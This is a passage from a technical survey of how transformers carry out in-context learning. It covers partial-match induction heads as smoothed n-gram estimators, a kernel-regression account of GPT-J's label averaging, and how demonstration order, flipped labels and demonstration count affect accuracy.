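The best prediction depends on how the experimenter draws the chains. A common choice is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities, drawn separately for each context. If its parameter $\alpha$ is 1, every possible set of probabilities is equally likely. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is then

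$$\frac{N_u(m) + \alpha}{N_u + \alpha |V|}$$

This is additive smoothing, which behaves as if each token had already followed the context $\alpha$ times. With $\alpha = 1$ it is Laplace's add-one rule. After a single match, add-one smoothing with a five-token vocabulary gives the token that came next a probability of 2/6. The correction matters less as the real counts grow, which is why exact counting can come close to the optimum in long sequences.

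### Partial matches

In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) asked what the same circuit computes when its sharpness is finite. Their two-layer construction has $k$ copying heads in the first layer. The first head copies the token one position back, the second the token two positions back, and so on, so position $j$ holds its own token $x_j$ and the $k$ tokens before it. Like Reddy's buffer, their simplified architecture stores the copies separately instead of adding them together.

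A single matching head in the second layer compares the current context with the stored context at every earlier position, token by token. Each agreement adds to the score:

$$\text{score}_j = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\,[\,x_{T-r+1} = x_{j-r}\,]$$

Here $T$ is the last position, and $\beta_r$ is the sharpness for the $r$-th most recent token, unrelated to $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ in Reddy's model. If every $\beta_r$ equals $\beta$, a context that matches in $c$ places gets an attention weight proportional to $e^{\beta c}$. This is the weighted-average predictor, with $c$ as the similarity and the next token as the label.

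The full estimator groups earlier positions by the set $M$ of places where their contexts match. Let $N_M$ be the number of positions that match in exactly those places, let $N_M(m)$ be the number of them that hold token $m$, and let $\beta_M$ be the sum of $\beta_r$ over the places in $M$. The predicted probability of $m$ is

$$\hat{p}(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_M e^{\beta_M} N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_M e^{\beta_M} N_M}$$

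The numerator sums the attention weights of all earlier occurrences of $m$, including those whose contexts match poorly. The denominator sums the weights of all earlier positions. Very large $\beta$ gives exact counting, and $\beta = 0$ gives the frequency of each token in the sequence.

The terms with $\kappa$ come from a special token at the beginning of the sequence. The matching head gives this token the score $\kappa$ regardless of the rest of the sequence. The token's value is a vector with $1/|V|$ in every entry, so the attention it receives adds equal probability to every token in the vocabulary. Without this special token, the two terms disappear.

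D'Angelo and colleagues get additive smoothing from this formula by setting $\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha|V|)$. The start token then has as much weight as $\alpha|V|$ exact matches, and the prediction converges to the additive rule as $\beta$ grows. The start token's share of the weight shrinks as real matches accumulate, as the share of the added counts does in additive smoothing.

### An example with two-token contexts

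Suppose a sequence drawn from a vocabulary of five tokens has ten earlier contexts of length 2. One matches the current context exactly and was followed by A. Four match in one position and five in neither, and all nine were followed by B. With $\beta = 2$, the exact match has a weight of 54.6, each half match 7.4 and each non-match 1.

| Estimator | A | B | Each of the other three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
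| Partial matching, β = 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Partial matching, β = 2 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Partial matching, β = 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Exact counting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add-one smoothing | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Partial matching, β = 2, with a start token worth five exact matches | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A overtakes B at $\beta = \ln 5$, or about 1.6. Partial matching and add-one smoothing both make the prediction less confident than exact counting does. Partial matching moves probability to B, which followed similar contexts, and still gives none to the three tokens that never appeared as labels. Add-one smoothing spreads the probability it moves evenly, regardless of the nine Bs.

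The better choice depends on whether similar contexts have similar continuations. If the experimenter drew each context's distribution independently, the nine Bs are no evidence about what follows the current context, and add-one smoothing is optimal. In text, what follows "an old" helps predict what follows "the old", so ignoring half matches discards useful evidence.

### Interpolation and back-off

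Builders of n-gram models had the same problem and developed several remedies. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing mixes the predictions from contexts of every length:

$$P(m) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \lambda_i\, \hat{p}_i(m), \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k} \lambda_i = 1$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the observed frequency after the last $i$ tokens, and $\hat{p}_0$ ignores the context altogether.

D'Angelo and colleagues showed that partial matching can take the same form. If all the $\beta_r$ are equal and there is no start token, write $\gamma = e^\beta - 1$. For each order $i$, let $K_i$ count every way of choosing $i$ places in which an earlier context matches the current one. An exact match with $k = 2$ counts once at order 0, twice at order 1 and once at order 2. The weight on order $i$ is then

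$$\lambda_i = \frac{\gamma^i K_i}{\sum_{j=0}^{k} \gamma^j K_j}$$

In the example above, $K_0 = 10$, $K_1 = 6$ and $K_2 = 1$. At $\beta = 2$, the three orders get weights of 0.11, 0.43 and 0.46. The orders give A probabilities of 0.10, 0.33 and 1, so the mixture gives A a probability of 0.61, as before.

Jelinek-Mercer smoothing uses the same $\lambda_i$ everywhere, usually tuned on separate data, but here they depend on the matches in each sequence. Without the one exact match, the weight on order 2 would drop to zero and orders 0 and 1 would get 0.26 and 0.74. The two methods also use different contexts. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing shortens a context by dropping its oldest token, so with $k = 2$ its first-order estimate uses only contexts that share the most recent token. Partial matching with equal $\beta_r$ gives contexts that share only the older token the same weight as contexts that share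 only the most recent one.

Back-off chooses one context length at a time. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes a model that looks up what follows "Holmes" if it has never seen "Sherlock Holmes", and uses overall word frequencies if it has never seen "Holmes" either. D'Angelo and colleagues relate partial matching at very high sharpness to Katz back-off, a 1987 version of this method. When no exact match exists, attention moves to the next-best matches without a separate rule. The correspondence is loose if all the $\beta_r$ are equal, because the next-best matches then include those on the older token alone. For $k = 2$, it is closer if $\beta_1$ is much larger than $\beta_2$, because matches on the most recent token then take nearly all the weight.

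Finite sharpness can also stand in for additive smoothing, since partial matches add something to most tokens' counts. D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate value of $\beta$ that makes this addition equal to $\alpha$ on average. With $\gamma = e^\beta - 1$ as before, and $n = T - k - 1$ for roughly the number of earlier positions, their result amounts to choosing $\beta$ so that

$$\left(1 + \frac{|V|}{\gamma}\right)^k = 1 + \frac{\alpha\, |V|^{k+1}}{n}$$

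With a vocabulary of five tokens, $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the solution for $\beta$ is about 1.6 for a sequence of 32 tokens and 4.4 for one of 1,024. Longer sequences require a sharper head, just as a kernel smoother requires a narrower bandwidth when there is more data. The head matches additive smoothing only on average over sequences. In a particular sequence, the partial matches may all favour one token, as they do in the example.

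Akyürek and colleagues had already found signs of learned smoothing in 2024. They compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of several other methods, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average distance to a 3-gram model with standard back-off was 0.21. The distance was smaller, 0.16, to a small neural network that received only the observed frequencies for contexts of length 0, 1 and 2 and learned how to combine them. The transformer's predictions were further from the true distributions of the artificial languages, at 0.36.

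### What trained transformers do

D'Angelo and colleagues tested their formula on chains with $k = 2$ and five tokens. They compared three kinds of two-layer model. In the first, the constructed model, they set the weights by hand and trained at most the $\beta$ values. The second had the same simplified architecture but learned its weights. The third was a standard transformer with 64-dimensional vectors, MLPs and layer normalization. They measured error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution, which is the average extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

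In one set of experiments, each context had an independently drawn distribution, so add-one smoothing was optimal. Without a start token, the constructed model with $\beta = 100$ behaved like exact counting and had a large error on short sequences. Setting $\beta$ by the approximate formula brought the error close to the optimum, and trained transformers behaved similarly, attending to both full and partial matches. With a start token, even the model with $\beta = 100$ was close to optimal. The trained model attended to exact matches and the start token, and gave little attention to partial matches, which carry no information in this task.

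The other experiments used a hierarchical prior, which makes partial matches informative. It starts from one base distribution, draws a distribution around it for each possible last token, and then draws the distribution for each two-token context around the one for its last token. The best prediction no longer has a simple formula. All three kinds of model had nearly the same error, and all substantially outperformed additive smoothing with any of the constants tested. The constructed model matched the fully trained transformers with only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, which is good evidence that partial matching accounts for their performance here. The attention patterns are further evidence. In every model, the first-layer heads copied tokens from one and two positions back, and the matching head attended to partial matches even when a start token was available.

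D'Angelo and colleagues gave their trained models some help. They fixed the start token's vector to the neutral one that the construction needs, so training did not have to discover it. They also trained models without a start token, and in the run whose weights they display, they set the first layer to copy before training began. That run tests whether training finds the matching rule when the copying heads are already in place.

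The random chains are also symmetric across tokens, since renaming the tokens gives an equally likely chain. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that if the starting weights have the same symmetry, idealised gradient descent in their simplified architecture preserves it. The matching head can then only test whether two tokens are the same. Natural text has no such symmetry, and a head could usefully treat "elderly" in an earlier context as a partial match for "old" in the current one.

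### Why recent tokens weigh more

Under the hierarchical prior, training made $\beta_1$ larger than $\beta_2$, so a context that shares the most recent token with the current one counts for more than a context that shares only the older token. Suppose $\beta_1 = 3$ and $\beta_2 = 1$ in the earlier example. Then A gets 0.39 if the four half matches share the recent token and 0.77 if they share the older one. With both values equal to 2, A gets 0.61 in either case.

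This ordering is reasonable under the prior because two contexts with the same recent token have distributions drawn around the same parent, while two that share only the older token generally have different parents. D'Angelo and colleagues present this as an interpretation and do not prove that the learned values are optimal. Finding the values of $\beta_r$ and $\kappa$ that minimize the expected loss remains an open problem for both priors.

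Constructions designed for exact counting don't help with this, because they all give the same result when the sharpness is very large. The powers-of-three encoding in *What One Cannot, Two Can* would favour the wrong half matches if its sharpness were finite, because it gives the oldest token the largest weight. With $k = 2$ and no repeated tokens, a context that shares only the older token with the current context has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it, compared with 0.1 for a context that shares only the recent token.

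Training may also have to determine which earlier tokens the model uses. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) proves that when a two-layer transformer is trained on n-gram data, it learns to match the positions that best balance the information they provide against the complexity they add.

### What counting matches leaves out

The mixture weights in partial matching depend on how many matches there are, not on how well each context length has predicted the sequence so far. If the older token is irrelevant in a particular sequence, the formula still uses it. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) studies chains whose order varies from prompt to prompt, where the best strategy weights each order by the evidence for it. Computing this evidence requires the observed frequencies after every context, but a single matching head retrieves only the frequencies for the current context. For chains of order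 1, the paper's construction uses as many second-layer heads as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) note that D'Angelo and colleagues compared their models only with count-based methods. Feder and Urbanke calculated the best possible prediction for several families of order-1 chains with up to 64 tokens. In one family, the distributions for all 64 contexts are distorted versions of a single hidden base distribution. When the current token has not appeared before, the partial-matching formula with $k = 1$ has no matches to use and reduces to token frequencies, perhaps mixed with a uniform distribution. Token frequencies are close to optimal under mild distortion. Under the strongest distortion tested, a predictor based on them lost 0.211 bits relative to the optimum after 64 tokens, while an eight-layer transformer lost only 0.012 bits.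 The transformer must therefore have used the earlier tokens in some better way than counting them.

In another family, the contexts share no base distribution, so other contexts give no useful information about an unseen one. The transformer predicted almost uniformly here, and token frequencies made predictions worse. The formula can reproduce this behaviour by weighting the start token heavily.

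Feder and Urbanke also measured how much matching improves prediction by training a second transformer on shuffled sequences, where it could learn token frequencies but matching didn't help. On chains where every context has the same distribution, the ordinary transformer did slightly worse than the second one, because matching only added noise. When the contexts differed moderately, its prediction after 64 tokens was 0.263 bits better than the second one's, almost exactly the 0.262 bits that the optimal predictor gained from the order of the tokens. These tests compare predictions and losses, so they don't show which attention heads produce the gain.

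## Whether language models average labels in this way

Small transformers learn to average labels when their training task rewards it. Language models train on ordinary text, which rarely looks like a list of demonstrations, so they might handle such prompts differently. *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argued that they also average labels and tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The paper called averaging a hypothesis, which the journal version, *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2025), changed to a "perspective".

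One argument that language models average labels in this way combines a theorem with three observations of GPT-J. According to the theorem, an ideal predictor of text, given many demonstrations, would approximate a kernel average, which weights each demonstration's label by its similarity to the test input. In GPT-J, the last token of the prompt attends to the labels, it tends to favour demonstrations similar to the test input, and the attention weights of a single head are enough to reproduce most of the model's answers.

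### The theorem about an ideal predictor

Han and colleagues assume that text comes from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states. Each state emits tokens with its own probabilities, and each task has its own starting state. A prompt contains demonstrations of one task, each followed by a delimiter such as a new line, and then the test input. The ideal predictor is given the hidden Markov model and uses Bayes' theorem to infer the task and predict the next token.

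Reading an input $x$ changes which hidden states are likely. With $S$ hidden states, an $S \times S$ matrix describes the change:

$$T_x = \prod_i \mathrm{diag}(p_{o_i})\, T$$

Here $T$ holds the transition probabilities, and $p_{o_i}$ lists how likely each state is to emit the input's $i$-th token. Writing the entries of $T_x$ as one long vector, $\mathrm{vec}(T_x)$, the kernel is

$$K(x, x') = \mathrm{vec}(T_x)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathrm{vec}(T_{x'})$$

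where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of these vectors in the training text. Inputs count as similar if they have similar effects on the hidden state. For a prompt with $n$ demonstrations and a vocabulary of $m$ tokens, the kernel average of the labels differs from the ideal prediction, with probability $1 - \delta$, by roughly

$$\eta^2 \epsilon_\theta + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{4m}{\delta}}$$

The second term shrinks as the prompt gets longer, but the first does not. It depends on the size of the matrices ($\eta$) and on how much the task's inputs differ from the training text ($\epsilon_\theta$). The average therefore converges to the ideal prediction only if the inputs resemble the training text.

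The kernel also differs from the softmax kernel of an attention head in an important way. It is a dot product, so it can be negative, and a demonstration labelled "positive" can count against that label. The theorem divides the sum by the total similarity, but the proof divides it by $n$. This gives the formula almost the same form as least squares, whose prediction can be written as

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(u_*^\top\, \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} u_i\right) y_i, \qquad \hat{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i u_i^\top$$

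Replacing each $u$ with $\mathrm{vec}(T_x)$, and the prompt's $\hat{\Sigma}$ with the covariance from training, gives the expression in the proof. This substitution works because the proof treats the label's probability as a linear function of the entries of $T_x$. The theorem therefore supports fitting a linear rule to suitable features at least as well as it supports averaging with positive weights. Han and colleagues call the link between their kernel and attention a "loose analogy".

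The bound probably also understates how long the prompt must be. The proof requires each demonstration's contribution to stay within a range of about 1, but under this kernel an input's similarity to itself can average as much as $S^2$, which is 10,000 for a model with 100 hidden states.

Two further assumptions come from earlier work by Xie and colleagues (2022). The first is that a delimiter always restarts the process at some task's starting state, though in real text a new line rarely makes everything before it irrelevant. The second is that tasks are easy to tell apart. The process can switch tasks at every delimiter, so a long run of demonstrations from one task is unlikely, and each demonstration must provide enough evidence to offset this. If the probability of a delimiter is at least 0.1 and the probability of moving to the task's starting state is at least 0.001, the theorem requires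 more than $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats, of evidence per demonstration.

Closely related tasks don't meet this requirement. Suppose one task labels film reviews by sentiment and another reverses the labels, with 10% of labels wrong in both. The reviews don't help distinguish the tasks, and each label provides only about 1.8 nats of evidence.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on text generated by hidden Markov models. They caution that their findings are not guaranteed to hold for real language, and note that proofs that language models are Bayesian rely on toy models that greatly simplify natural text.

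Even under its assumptions, the theorem describes an ideal predictor, not a transformer. Han and colleagues argue that a transformer would favour the kernel average because the direct calculation requires $2n$ matrix multiplications in a row, too many for a fixed number of layers. Once earlier layers have encoded the inputs, a single attention layer could compute the average. However, matrices can be multiplied in pairs, so 64 of them can be reduced to one in six rounds. GPT-J has 28 layers, so depth alone doesn't rule out the direct calculation for prompts of ordinary length.

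Nobody knows the hidden Markov model behind natural text, if there is one, so Han and colleagues could not compute their kernel for GPT-J. They instead tested whether GPT-J's attention looks like that of a model that averages labels.

### Where the last token attends

The main test used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. For each test sentence, Han and colleagues built one prompt and recorded the last token's attention across the prompt in all 448 heads. They stretched or compressed every demonstration to the same length so they could average the results.

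Most of the attention went to the end of the test sentence, especially in the first three layers. Much of the rest went to the first few tokens of the prompt and to the labels. The weighted-average predictor requires this concentration on labels, although here the labels share attention with the rest of the prompt.

Attending to a label doesn't guarantee that a head copies it, as the translation head studied by Olsson and colleagues showed. Han and colleagues therefore checked what information was available to the heads. They used ridge regression to predict each demonstration's label from a head's value vectors. They also used it to predict, from the head's key vectors, which word GPT-J would choose after reading only that demonstration's input. Both predictions were generally most accurate at the position that received the most attention. The keys and values therefore contain the kind of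 information the formula requires, but a regression can also recover information the model never uses.

### What GPT-J treats as similar

To test whether attention follows similarity, Han and colleagues needed a substitute for their kernel. They gave GPT-J each input on its own, recorded the probabilities $P(o \mid x)$ for the next token, and took the dot product:

$$\mathrm{sim}(x_1, x_2) = \sum_o P(o \mid x_1)\, P(o \mid x_2)$$

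They then correlated this similarity with the attention that each demonstration received. They say the correlations were not high, and attribute this to information lost in reducing $T_x$ to next-token probabilities. They put more weight on the finding that the heads with the strongest correlations were largely those whose weights best reproduced GPT-J's answers.

The similarity measure depends on how confident the next-token predictions are as well as how alike they are, which may weaken the correlations. If only two next tokens are possible, an input with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a similarity of 0.5 both to itself and to an input with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The second input has a similarity of 0.82 to itself.

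A larger problem is that this measures similarity between predictions, not inputs. Two reviews with no words in common count as similar if GPT-J predicts the same next word after both. If earlier layers have already classified every review in the prompt as positive or negative, a head that attends to reviews in the same class as the test sentence will usually find the right label, but the earlier layers will have done most of the classification. As with the data-table model of Miftachov and colleagues, the formula could describe the final average well and still explain little of how GPT-J recognizes sentiment.

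### Reproducing the answers with one head

For their most direct test, Han and colleagues took each head's weights and averaged the labels by hand. The weight $a_i$ was the highest attention that the head gave to any token of demonstration $i$, including the tokens of its input. The reconstructed answer was the label with the largest weighted share:

$$\tilde{y} = \arg\max \frac{\sum_i a_i\, y_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

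The best heads were in layers 16 to 21. On SST-2, the answers reconstructed from the best head matched GPT-J's up to 89.2% of the time and the true labels 86.4% of the time. GPT-J was right 89.6% of the time.

Two methods that are usually right will often agree, so their errors are more informative than their overall agreement. If all three percentages describe the same test sentences, GPT-J and the head were both wrong on about 6.6% of them, compared with the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. This is decent evidence of a connection, although some shared errors would occur anyway because some reviews are hard for any method.

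The paper's tables give different results for SST-2, with an accuracy of 80.5% for GPT-J and an agreement of 86.4%. They also cover five other tasks:

| Task | Agreement with GPT-J, best head for the task | Agreement with GPT-J, one head for all tasks | GPT-J's accuracy | Accuracy of averaging with the best head | Accuracy of averaging with a sentence encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.4% | 81.7% | 80.5% | 78.9% | 50.3% |
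| Rotten Tomatoes | 83.6% | 71.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% | 47.8% |
| MNLI | 62.8% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 97.4% | 32.1% |
| Hate speech | 76.8% | 74.0% | 53.9% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Irony | 73.2% | 64.2% | 51.9% | 58.4% | 49.1% |
| Offensive language | 76.8% | 74.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 58.8% |

The sentence encoder in the last column is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a separate small model that turns sentences into vectors. Weighting the labels by the similarity between these vectors gives chance performance on SST-2. A weighted average therefore works on SST-2 only with the right kernel, and GPT-J's head provides a much better one than the encoder does.

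The other rows are weaker evidence. On the three tasks that use tweets (hate speech, irony and offensive language), GPT-J was only 52% to 54% accurate at choosing between two labels. If the model and the head each predicted one particular label, the same for both, on 85% of inputs, they would agree about 75% of the time by chance. The MNLI figures cannot all be right if they describe one head on one set of inputs. A head with 97.4% accuracy can agree with a model with 38.3% accuracy on at most 40.9% of inputs, but the reported agreement is 62.8%. The heads' results for hate speech and offensive language are also identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

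Picking the best of 448 heads inflates the agreement, but not by enough to explain the SST-2 result. If every head guessed at random on 500 sentences, the best head would typically agree with GPT-J about 57% of the time. The choice of head matters more on other tasks. Using one head for all six tasks lowers the agreement by 12 percentage points on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews, and by 9 points on the irony task. If GPT-J does average labels, it may use different heads for different tasks, or several at once.

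Having only two labels also makes the test lenient. The reconstructed answer is correct whenever more than half of the weight falls on the right label, whether that share is 51% or 99%. Very different weights can give the same answers, so the experiment cannot estimate the sharpness. A much stricter test would compare the model's probabilities with the weighted shares on a task with many labels.

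Han and colleagues also did not intervene on the heads. A head could attend to the matching labels because GPT-J has already computed its answer, in which case changing the head's attention would have little effect. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) later provided evidence from interventions. It describes a circuit in which the model finds demonstrations whose representations resemble the test input's and copies their labels. It reports that disabling the proposed steps seriously damages in-context learning, though other mechanisms solve the same tasks in parallel. This supports the claim that retrieval by similarity is a cause of the model's answers, but does not establish that the copied labels combine in the proportions the formula gives.

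### The order of the demonstrations

Language models' answers depend on the order of the demonstrations, whereas a weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Han and colleagues concede that their account cannot explain this order dependence. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that in 2021, changing only the order of the demonstrations could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and that a 2022 study found orders that reduced accuracy to nearly random levels.

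They then compared the effect of reordering demonstrations with the effect of choosing different ones. For each task they drew ten sets of demonstrations and tried ten orders of each, using models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across sets in the same order. A standard deviation of 2 points implies a typical gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. The gaps in early reports for GPT-3 were much larger, though on different tasks.

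In classification, the order of the demonstrations mattered nearly as much as the choice of demonstrations. It mattered somewhat less in tasks where the model writes out an answer, such as mathematics problems. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than choice. Larger models were usually less sensitive to order, but there were exceptions. For example, the standard deviation across orders was 1.8 points for the smallest Llama 3 model and 2.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. Li, Wang and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models.

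For classification, they sorted the demonstrations by label before applying each order, so an order also determined which labels came first and last. Testing 16 to 32 orders on separate data was enough to find one with over 98% of the best order's accuracy. For mathematics, the best order for one dataset was no better than a random order on another. A general preference for recent demonstrations would therefore not explain the whole effect of order.

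A small change to the formula allows for some dependence on order. If a head adds a bonus $b_i$ to the score for each position in the prompt, the weights become

$$w_i \propto \exp\big(\beta\, s(u_*, u_i) + b_i\big)$$

With two equally similar demonstrations and a bonus of 0.5 for the later one, the later label gets a weight of 0.62, and swapping the demonstrations reverses the prediction. The prediction is still an average of the labels, but the weights depend on the order of the demonstrations as well as their similarity.

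Order can also affect the input vectors. In a language model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a demonstration's representation can depend on the demonstrations before it but not on those after it. Adding a positional bonus would not capture this. Either kind of dependence could be useful if the order carried information, but in most experiments the demonstrations are independent. *Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning* (2025) reports that a method designed to ignore order outperformed earlier methods on most of its benchmarks, so sensitivity to order looks more like a defect of these models than a better way to use demonstrations.

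### Random and flipped labels

If the labels in the prompt are random, their average contains no information about the test input, and the predictor can't do better than chance. Han and colleagues acknowledge that language models are more robust than this, citing experiments by Min and colleagues (2022), and suggest that models also rely on implicit reasoning and on linguistic cues in the prompt.

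Flipped labels provide a sharper test because they are consistently wrong. If every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and vice versa, the weighted-average predictor should learn the reversed task exactly as well as the original. A model that also uses in-weights learning should do worse on the reversed task than on the original.

The following example adds such knowledge to the average. Let $w$ be the total weight on demonstrations with the same true sentiment as the test review. The head multiplies the average by $c$ and adds it to the logits, and the model's own knowledge adds $a$ to the true label. With correct labels, the true label's logit exceeds the other's by

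$$a + c\,(2w - 1)$$

With flipped labels the plus sign becomes a minus. If $w = 0.9$ and $c = 3$, the true label gets these probabilities:

| | Correct labels | Random labels, evenly balanced | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alone ($a = 0$) | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Average plus in-weights knowledge ($a = 2$) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

In the second row, random labels have little effect and flipped labels are barely enough to change the answer, even though the head averages labels as before. Robustness to random labels is therefore evidence that averaging doesn't explain the whole model, but it isn't evidence against heads that average.

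Experiments in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) fit this combination better than either extreme. The model had to answer "No" when the correct answer was "Yes" and the reverse. Learning from the prompt alone did very badly, in line with an earlier result by Kossen and colleagues (2023), while methods that also updated the model's weights did much better. With fewer than ten examples, a model fine-tuned without demonstrations in its prompts appeared to do better than the methods that used demonstrations, because its answers were close to chance while those methods were still answering the original task.

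More demonstrations can help a model adopt flipped labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested this on financial news with three sentiment labels. The model eventually adopted the flipped labels, but needed substantially more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning: Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels* (2025) describes the difficulty of flipping labels as a competition between what the model predicts without demonstrations and what the demonstrations imply.

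Every model tested in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) learned flipped labels from the prompt on tasks such as hate-speech detection. These included Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens. Models with self-attention gained the most from additional examples. But since the Mamba models learned the flipped labels without attention, success on this test does not by itself show that a model averages labels through attention.

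A related test replaces the label words with an unrelated set. Han and colleagues treat the resulting drop in accuracy as evidence for their account, on the grounds that averaging unfamiliar labels leads the model to different answers. However, if the prompt consistently uses "apple" for positive and "chair" for negative, the weighted-average predictor gives "apple" exactly the probability it gave "positive". A drop in accuracy under a consistent replacement would therefore suggest that the model relies on the original words' meanings.

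Averaging explains two of the other examples more naturally. Accuracy rises when the demonstrations are similar to the test input, as it should if closer inputs reduce the bias of the average, and falls when the demonstrations come from an unrelated source. Many other accounts of in-context learning would also predict both effects, so the effects don't help much in choosing between accounts.

### More demonstrations

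Kernel smoothing has known rates at which the error falls as observations accumulate, and these rates are power laws. Arora and colleagues asked what shape the improvement takes in practice. They tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality questions and a safety test. They filled most of each model's context window with demonstrations and recorded the probability of the correct or expected response after each one. They then fitted four formulas to the curves. The fitting error is relative to the average probability, and $n_c$, $C$, $K$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants:

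| Formula | Form of the loss | Mean fitting error |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | $C n^{-\alpha} + K$ | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | $C (1 + n/n_c)^{-\alpha} + K$ | 0.164 |
| Bayesian | evidence for competing tasks | 0.163 |
| Logistic | $C / (1 + (n/n_c)^{-\alpha}) + K$ | 0.160 |

The last three formulas level off at both ends when plotted against the logarithm of $n$. The power law levels off only for long prompts, and its loss becomes infinite as $n$ approaches 0.

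In the Bayesian formula, each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the task it comes from. Suppose the intended task has a prior probability of 0.01 and gives each demonstrated response a probability of 0.9, while the alternative task gives it 0.3. Each demonstration then triples the odds in favour of the intended task. The predicted probability of the next response is 0.31 with no demonstrations, 0.35 after two, 0.57 after four, 0.83 after six and 0.89 after eight. It rises slowly at first, fastest when the two tasks are about equally likely, and slowly again once the intended task is clear.

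Han and colleagues' theorem applies only to the upper end of such a curve. They first prove that the ideal predictor becomes almost certain of the task, then compare its predictions for that task with the kernel average. The two can differ greatly while the predictor is still uncertain about the task, which is when performance improves fastest.

Anil and colleagues had earlier derived how attention could implement in-context learning in a way that produces a power law. Arora and colleagues conclude that those derivations "must not capture the real mechanism", because formulas that level off at both ends fit real models' curves better. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. The power law's average error is only about 5% higher than the logistic formula's, and most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. The logistic and bounded power-law formulas also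 have an extra parameter for each task.

The Bayesian formula extrapolated better in small transformers trained on hidden Markov models. When Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve, the Bayesian one had an error of 0.049 on the rest, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic. Other formulas fit the real language models equally well, so they do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

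A head that averages labels can also produce a curve that levels off at both ends. Suppose all demonstrations are equally similar to the test input, and the rest of the prompt receives as much attention as $n_0$ demonstrations would. The share of attention that doesn't go to the labels is then

$$1 - \frac{n}{n + n_0} = \left(1 + \frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{-1}$$

This has the form of the bounded power law with $\alpha = 1$. With $n_0 = 8$, the labels get 11% of the attention after one demonstration, 50% after eight and 89% after 64. The curves are therefore evidence against the version of the predictor in which the labels always get all the attention, but not against averaging in general.

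Flipped labels could separate the two explanations better. In the earlier example with $a = 2$ and $c = 3$, this head needs more than 40 flipped demonstrations to overturn the model's prior knowledge. If $a$ were 3, no number would be enough, because the average can never contribute more than $c\,(2w - 1) = 2.4$. In the Bayesian formula, enough demonstrations overcome any prior above zero. When Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the tuned model had lower fitted priors for unsafe behaviour, but the fitted probability of that behaviour still rose to its ceiling with enough demonstrations. An averaging head with a large enough $c$ could produce the same result. A decisive test would therefore have to vary the strength of the model's prior knowledge and check whether extra demonstrations eventually stop helping.

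## What real induction heads do that the predictor leaves out

The weighted-average predictor takes one vector per input, compares the vectors in a single head and copies the labels. Language models differ from it in all three ways. Some differences only make the average more elaborate, but others produce answers that no average of the prompt's labels could give.

### Gathering an input into one vector

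A film review can run to dozens of tokens, so a model has to condense it before a head can compare it with another review. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* traces how this happens in two Llama 3 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Falcon models (7 and 40 billion), using six sentence-classification tasks. The prompts usually contain four demonstrations, each made up of a text, a connecting token such as the colon in "Label:", and a label. The paper divides the computation into three steps:

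1. The colon after each text gathers information about the text's meaning.
2. Each label copies this information from the colon before it.
3. The colon after the test input attends to labels that carry similar information and copies from them.

Steps 2 and 3 are the induction circuit, and the formula assumes that step 1 has already happened. To find where the gathered information ends up, the researchers checked whether the vectors at each position place the same texts near each other as the vectors from a separate sentence encoder do. The vectors at the colon matched the encoder's best. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the match built up over roughly the first 28 of its 80 layers. It also improved when more demonstrations came before the text, so the vectors that the formula takes as given depend partly on the rest of the prompt.

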